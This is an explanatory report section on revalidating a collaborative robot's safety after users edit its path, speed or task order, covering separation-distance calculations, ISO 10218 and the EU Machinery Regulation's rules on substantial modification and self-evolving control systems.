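5. Remove the hazards or reduce the risks.

In the last step, the manufacturer has to remove hazards through design where possible, then add protection such as a scanner, and only then warn users about the remaining risks.

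The assessment of the pump station relied on a particular path, speed and order of steps. The arm stayed within a marked area, moved at no more than 0.5 m per second, and approached the clamp only after the worker pressed the button. A laser scanner stopped the arm if anyone came within 0.8 m of its path.

The scanner needs this distance because the person keeps walking while the arm reacts and brakes. A simplified calculation is:

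*d* = *v*ₚ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ*t*₁ + *v*ᵣ*t*₂ ÷ 2 + *m*

Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the arm's speed, *t*₁ is the reaction time, *t*₂ is the braking time, and *m* is a margin for measurement errors. The next table assumes a person walking at 1.6 m per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, steady braking and a margin of 0.2 m.

| Arm's speed | Braking time | Person's movement | Arm's movement | Margin | Distance needed |
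|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m per second | 0.2 s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 1.0 m per second | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |

### How the three edits invalidate it

If the worker doubles the speed and the scanner still reacts at 0.8 m, the arm can't stop in time. It would hit someone walking straight towards it about a third of a second after the scanner detected them, while still moving at roughly 0.4 m per second. A heavier part could have a similar effect at the original speed, because the arm would take longer to brake.

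Moving a waypoint can leave too little distance between a person and the arm, even if the speed doesn't change. If the new point is 0.3 m closer to the walkway and the scanner's boundary stays where it was, a person crossing the boundary may be only 0.5 m from the arm, less than the 0.78 m it still needs. The new path might also take a sharp part past the worker's face, or leave a narrow gap between the arm and a post.

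The calculation doesn't include the order of the tasks. If the worker moves "fetch next housing" ahead of "wait for button" to save a few seconds, the program will send the arm to the bench while the worker's hands are still at the clamp. If the scanner is connected to a separate safety controller, which can stop the arm whatever the task program commands, the arm stays still and the edit saves no time. If the button check in the program was the only protection, the edit has removed it, as moving "stop" below "carry part" did for the factory robot.

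### The program is part of what gets validated

The main international standard for such stations is ISO 10218. Its second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), defines a "robot application" as the robot with its gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment. The new edition emphasises the whole application rather than the robot system alone. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. A light, padded arm may therefore be suitable for use near people when running one program but not another.

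All three edits change the task program or its settings, so the application in use is no longer exactly the one somebody validated. The definition has no minimum size of change below which this stops being true. ISO also includes clauses on monitoring speed limits and on validating the settings of safety functions, with a mandatory annex on separation distance. For the pump station, a sensible recheck would cover:

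- after the waypoint edit, the distances to people and the gaps along the whole arm's new path
- after the speed edit, the stopping time with the heaviest part and the scanner's settings
- after the order edit, where the worker's hands are at every step

The earlier methods for rechecking an edited program can help check the order of steps and the simulated movement, but someone still has to measure how quickly the real arm stops.

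Following an ISO standard is voluntary. CEN, the European standards body, adopted this one as *Robotics* (2025). Under the Machinery Regulation, though, a machine that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements only if the standard was written for that purpose and its reference is in the EU's Official Journal. *Robotics* covers only industrial workplaces where public access is restricted. It excludes service robots and consumer products, so it would not apply to a robot that clears tables in a café or cooks in someone's home.

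### When the person who edits becomes the manufacturer

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, confirms the date. A notice from Cyprus's labour inspectorate, reported in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, gives 14 January, but a correction in the official text changed the date to 20 January.

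A change counts as a "substantial modification" under the European Union rules if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

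Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They have to assess its risks, prepare the technical documentation, declare on their sole responsibility that the machine meets the requirements, and attach the CE marking. They must also keep the documents for at least ten years. The Regulation refers to a "natural or legal person" and doesn't specify whether the employee or the employer is responsible when an employee makes the change at work. Presumably it is the employer. People who modify their own machine for their own non-professional use are exempt.

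Each of the three edits might or might not meet the definition. The table applies the definition literally, but a court or regulator might interpret it differently.

| Edit | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint moved 0.3 m | The existing scanner can cover the new path | The new path needs a second scanner, connected to the safety controller |
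| Speed doubled to 1.0 m per second | There is room to set the existing scanner to 1.30 m | The walkway is too close, so the station needs a gate that stops the arm when it opens |
| Next housing fetched before the button press | The separate safety controller still keeps the arm away from the worker | The new order needs a light curtain, connected to the safety controller, that stops the arm when a hand breaks its beams |

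The worker can't tell which column applies without a new risk assessment. The definition also depends on what protection the change requires, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Moving "stop" below "carry part" could injure someone, but moving the branch back fixes the problem without a new device, so on a literal reading this edit would not make anyone a manufacturer. Other duties may still apply, because the Regulation lets countries set their own rules to protect people who install or use machines.

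The test is stricter for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product already on the market in a way that *might* affect its compliance, even if the change needs no new guard.

A manufacturer who supplies a robot with an editor should foresee that people will use it. This probably keeps ordinary edits outside the definition of a substantial modification, but it also brings them and predictable misuse into the manufacturer's own risk assessment. The practical solution is to assess a range of edits in advance. For the pump station, the editor might accept any waypoint inside the marked area at up to 0.5 m per second, provided the manufacturer has tested the most dangerous combination of waypoint and speed.

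### What the control system has to prevent

The European Union rules also require the manufacturer to set limits for the control system's safety functions. The system must not allow changes to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether they are made by an operator or by the machine, including while it is learning. If raising the speed to 1.0 m per second would be dangerous, the design should prevent the worker from doing it, because a warning on the screen would not be enough.

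The same rule would cause problems for a system like ILBERT if a user's confirmation could lower the robot's minimum distance to people. The designer would have to either exclude that limit from learning or show that changing it could not create a hazard.

There are further requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

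- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.

The initial risk assessment also has to cover hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour evolves as intended. This partly answers Eder and colleagues' objection that a robot learning a new task "on the fly" has no finished task to assess, because the manufacturer can assess the limits within which the robot will learn. But those limits also restrict what a user can teach. If the defined task at the pump station is moving housings, a worker who demonstrates how to hand over a screwdriver may be taking the robot outside that task.

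The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that revises its own behaviour tree after each correction seems to fit the term, while one whose tree nobody can change after training probably doesn't. The term fits less well when a worker drags a branch to a new place, because the worker is changing the logic by hand, but the general ban on dangerous changes by operators still applies.

The safety assessment a machine needs depends on what its learned part does. For most machines, the manufacturer can do this assessment alone. If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body must take part, but only in assessing that system. A learned task model that decides when to fetch a housing would not need this outside assessment if a separate controller keeps people safe. If the model's own learned "stop" branch provides the protection, it would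 seem to perform a safety function. This is a strong legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep the stop outside the model that users edit.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into machinery law. The European Commission must add these requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendments.

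### Eight people who designed their own paths

A small study in Munich tested one of these edits. Eight people used a spatial input device to design their own paths for a robot, and the researchers compared these with paths that engineers had prepared. Acceptance tended to be higher with the participants' own paths, and the distance between person and robot was slightly larger. The robot never came closer than the required minimum distance.

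With both kinds of path, the robot used speed and separation monitoring, a safety function that slows or stops it when a person comes too close. The result therefore shows that the minimum distances held when people changed the path and the monitoring stayed in place, not that the participants designed safe paths. This is encouraging for the waypoint edit at the pump station, provided the scanner accounts for the arm's new position.

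Even this conclusion is tentative because the study had only eight participants. If 30% of users would design a path that led to a violation, a group of eight would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The slightly larger distances may also be due to chance. The participants changed only the path, so the study provides no evidence about higher speeds or a different order of tasks. People may be less cautious with speed, since users in Zhang and colleagues' living-room study mostly increased it.

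### A manufacturer's warning about user changes

The robot in that living room was a Stretch, made by Hello Robot. The company's *Robot Safety Guide* for the Stretch RE1 warns that users can make the robot more dangerous by changing its hardware or software. The robot comes with conservative limits on its speed and force, but its software is open, so users can make it move at unsafe speeds and apply unsafe forces. Researchers who change the robot do so at their own risk.

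Stretch has a button that pauses its main joints, but Hello Robot gives no safety guarantee for it and states that it is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop. The guide requires an experienced researcher to watch the robot at all times. The software also restricts fast driving when the arm is raised and the gripper extends beyond the base, because the robot could topple or catch on something. A user who removed this restriction to save time might not notice the danger until the robot hit a door threshold.

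Such a warning is reasonable for a research robot under constant supervision. Hello Robot states that Stretch RE1 lacks the certification needed for home use, and the Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. The builder of the pump station couldn't rely on a warning in this way, because the law puts warnings last, after safe design and protective measures.

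### Why accident figures may not reveal dangerous edits

Accident records could show how often edits like these injure people, but only if investigators note that someone had changed the program. The European Union uses accident data to decide which kinds of machine need stricter assessment. The data must cover at least the preceding four years and can come from sources such as the European Injury Database and Eurostat's statistics on accidents at work. Member States had to provide their first information by July 2025 and must provide more every five years after that.

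Reports under the Regulation cover each category of machine and include the characteristics of known accidents and serious near misses. The Regulation doesn't specifically require anyone to record whether a worker was teaching the robot or had recently edited its program, so the figures can't isolate injuries caused by edits unless an investigator adds that detail. A total for all robot accidents would poorly estimate the danger from editing because it would include accidents from mechanical failures and maintenance work. Estimating the risk per edit would require both a reliable count of injuries after edits and the number of edits people make.

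The machines may hold some of the missing information. The Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If an investigator found that someone had moved a waypoint the day before an accident, they would have good reason to examine that edit, though the timing alone wouldn't prove that it caused the accident. The Regulation also requires the machine to be able to log new versions of safety software for five years. However, this log is only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements, so researchers couldn't simply use it to count accidents.
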